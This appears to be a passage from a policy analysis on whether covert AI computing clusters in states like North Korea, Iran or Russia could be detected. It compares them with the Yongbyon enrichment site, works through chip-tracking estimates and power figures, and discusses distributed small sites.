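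Three days later, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said publicly that the building resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. North Korea has declared neither building. In March 2026, Grossi added that the new building's power supply and cooling capacity were also similar to Kangson's.

CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) reached the same conclusion from satellite images. The site has cooling units, fuel tanks, a probable standby generator and a line of pylons coming in from the north. The main building measures about 120 by 48 metres, compared with 115 by 52 at Kangson. Epoch AI looks for much the same equipment when it identifies data centers.

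The plant's power use is not public, but it is probably tiny compared with a cluster's. Modern commercial centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. If North Korea's machines need four times as much and the plant performs 50,000 units of work a year, the plant uses 10 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.1 MW. Both assumptions could be badly wrong, so 1 to 5 MW is a reasonable range. The 50 MW cluster would draw 12 to 60 times as much, and the reference load 240 to 1,200 times as much.

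An AI cluster would stand out even in a building the size of the Yongbyon enrichment plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a 10 MW AI facility occupies roughly 2,000 square metres. At that density, the floor area at Yongbyon could hold almost 30 MW of computers. Those computers would need at least six times as much cooling as the enrichment plant probably does, and analysts would very likely notice the difference.

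Yongbyon is a favorable case for the analysts, however, because governments and researchers have photographed the complex regularly for decades and had Kangson for comparison. Kangson went up in the early 2000s, but researchers did not identify it publicly until 2018. Intelligence agencies may have known about it much earlier. A cluster in an ordinary industrial district might also go unnoticed for a while, at least by the public. The reference load would be much harder to miss because it would use about 42% of the country's electricity.

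Even at Yongbyon, nobody outside North Korea has confirmed what the building is for. CSIS urges caution because of an earlier case at Kumch'ang-ni, where the United States suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility. American inspectors visited in 1999 and found empty tunnels. The images had correctly shown a large excavation, but the suspicion about its purpose was wrong.

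### How much computing could stay hidden?

Published estimates mostly cover how many chips governments could locate, or how large a site must be before observers are likely to find it. These are different from the probability of finding a particular covert site.

The most optimistic figures come from proposals for a US-China agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most of the chips are in giant data centers, and investigators could use sales records to find many of the others. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare.

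Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If 1.5% of them stayed hidden, those roughly 300,000 chips would provide a quarter of the reference load's computing, assuming each was as fast as an H100. The team that produced the 98.5% figure also disagrees about it. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

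Both estimates depend on governments cooperating and opening their records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, without that help, Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for November 2026 was higher, at about 45% of global AI computing capacity. TechSpot reports that some of the sites Epoch AI found had not appeared in any news report, rumor or existing database. Iran and North Korea would be unlikely to open their records, so 15% and 45% may be better guides than 98.5% to what independent researchers can do there. Intelligence agencies should be better at finding a large site than either figure suggests, since they can combine satellite images with intercepted communications and informants.

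Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The reference load, at 1.27 million H100e, is almost 13 times the top of their range.

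Records of chip ownership leave more room for doubt. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. In principle, a million chips are enough for most of a reference load.

Putting all the chips in one place would be a much bigger problem than acquiring them, though. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a million would need 1.3 GW. That would be 45% of North Korea's average electricity output, but less than 1% of Russia's peak demand. The site might not be noticeable in Russia's national electricity figures, but it would still need power lines and several hundred large chillers.

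### Would many small sites escape?

The strongest doubts about detection concern small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is probably harder to detect than past weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity.

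Small sites could also work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers someone who secretly collects thousands of chips and spreads them across sites too small to require reporting. MIRI, a research institute that has drafted an international agreement to restrict AI development, therefore wants to limit both the size of unmonitored clusters and the speed of the network links between them.

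This worry is reasonable for a modest research program, but less so for a frontier cluster. Reaching 1 GW of IT power would take 100 sites of 10 MW each, and every site would need chips, electrical equipment, cooling, staff and a fast network connection. Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could expose a site even if satellite images did not.

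Using more sites also creates more chances for a leak. If each of the 100 sites had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 63%. With a 5% chance per site, it would be over 99%. In practice, the risks are connected, because investigators who find one site can question its staff and trace its suppliers and cables to other sites.

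Iran's illegal cryptocurrency mines are the best counterexample, since they draw an estimated 1.8 GW in total and many have survived years of searches. But they don't need the fast links that a training cluster does.

Less efficient chips make a site even harder to hide. A site of 100,000 H100e would draw about 95 MW at a PUE of 1.2 with the chips planned for Stargate UAE, but about 250 MW with Huawei chips like those at Horinger. A sanctioned state using the less efficient chips would therefore have to hide more than two and a half times as much power and heat, though the site would provide only 8% of the reference load's computing.
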